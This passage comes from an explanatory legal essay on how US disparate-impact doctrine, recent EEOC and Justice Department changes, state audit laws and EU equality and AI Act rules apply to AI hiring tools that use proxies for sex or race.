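
If courts adopted this reading, the firm could hire on experience without a validity study. The opinion includes a complaint that such studies must meet as many as 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The firm would then have little reason to adjust its model, so A would keep her job and women would hold one job in four. If the firm used hair length anyway, G's case would be stronger, because requirements meant to increase racial diversity are arbitrary barriers under the opinion.

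Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects people of every race and sex, so it doesn't force employers to favour anyone. Burrows adds that the law gives employers a reason to check that an AI hiring tool measures something the job requires. Burrows cites a 2021 settlement for women a trucking company rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

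In that case, a claim based on group statistics protected qualified individuals. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the claim could well have failed, because the company would have needed only a plausible link between the test and driving a truck.

In an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Kim and Olatunde Johnson also argue that the opinion wrongly treats disparate impact doctrine as a demand for racial proportionality and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) describes a statement by former EEOC leaders, who say that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

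The critics are right that an employer may keep a gap of any size in selection rates if its practice is job-related and no equally good alternative exists. But employers still face pressure to narrow the gap. The guidelines influenced how one vendor, Pymetrics, built its models, because it treated the 80% rule as binding even though the rule is not law. This doesn't show that any employer chose applicants by race.

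The EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith, which makes any open preference riskier. *Johnson* remains valid precedent. In July the commission also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, report Lucas's argument that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate.

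The EEOC next plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360 reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the official method for validating a test but would not change Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts, and rejected applicants can still sue.

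### The states

Ogletree Deakins warns employers that many states and cities are moving the other way, adopting their own disparate-impact standards and requiring audits of hiring tools. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Since 2023, New York City has required annual audits that compare selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two. These audits could show that a tool rejects most Black women, but not that it has replaced some women with others.

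An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. The second prohibition is closer to A's problem because it concerns how a model produces its results, but it covers only one proxy.

### European Union law

EU law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law has no general four-fifths rule for measuring that disadvantage.

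The EU's Court of Justice reached a result much like *Manhart* in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The court has also limited positive action. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex. A lower hiring threshold for women would face the same objection.

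The EU is more explicit than the United States about using group membership to check a model. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes hiring tools as high-risk and lets their developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

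EU data protection law does not class sex as a sensitive category, so a developer needs only an ordinary legal basis to record it. The AI Act's permission covers data handling, and the equality directives still determine whether the corrected model is lawful. An applicant like A would have the same difficulty proving indirect discrimination as in the United States, because the hair-length rule does not disadvantage women as a group.
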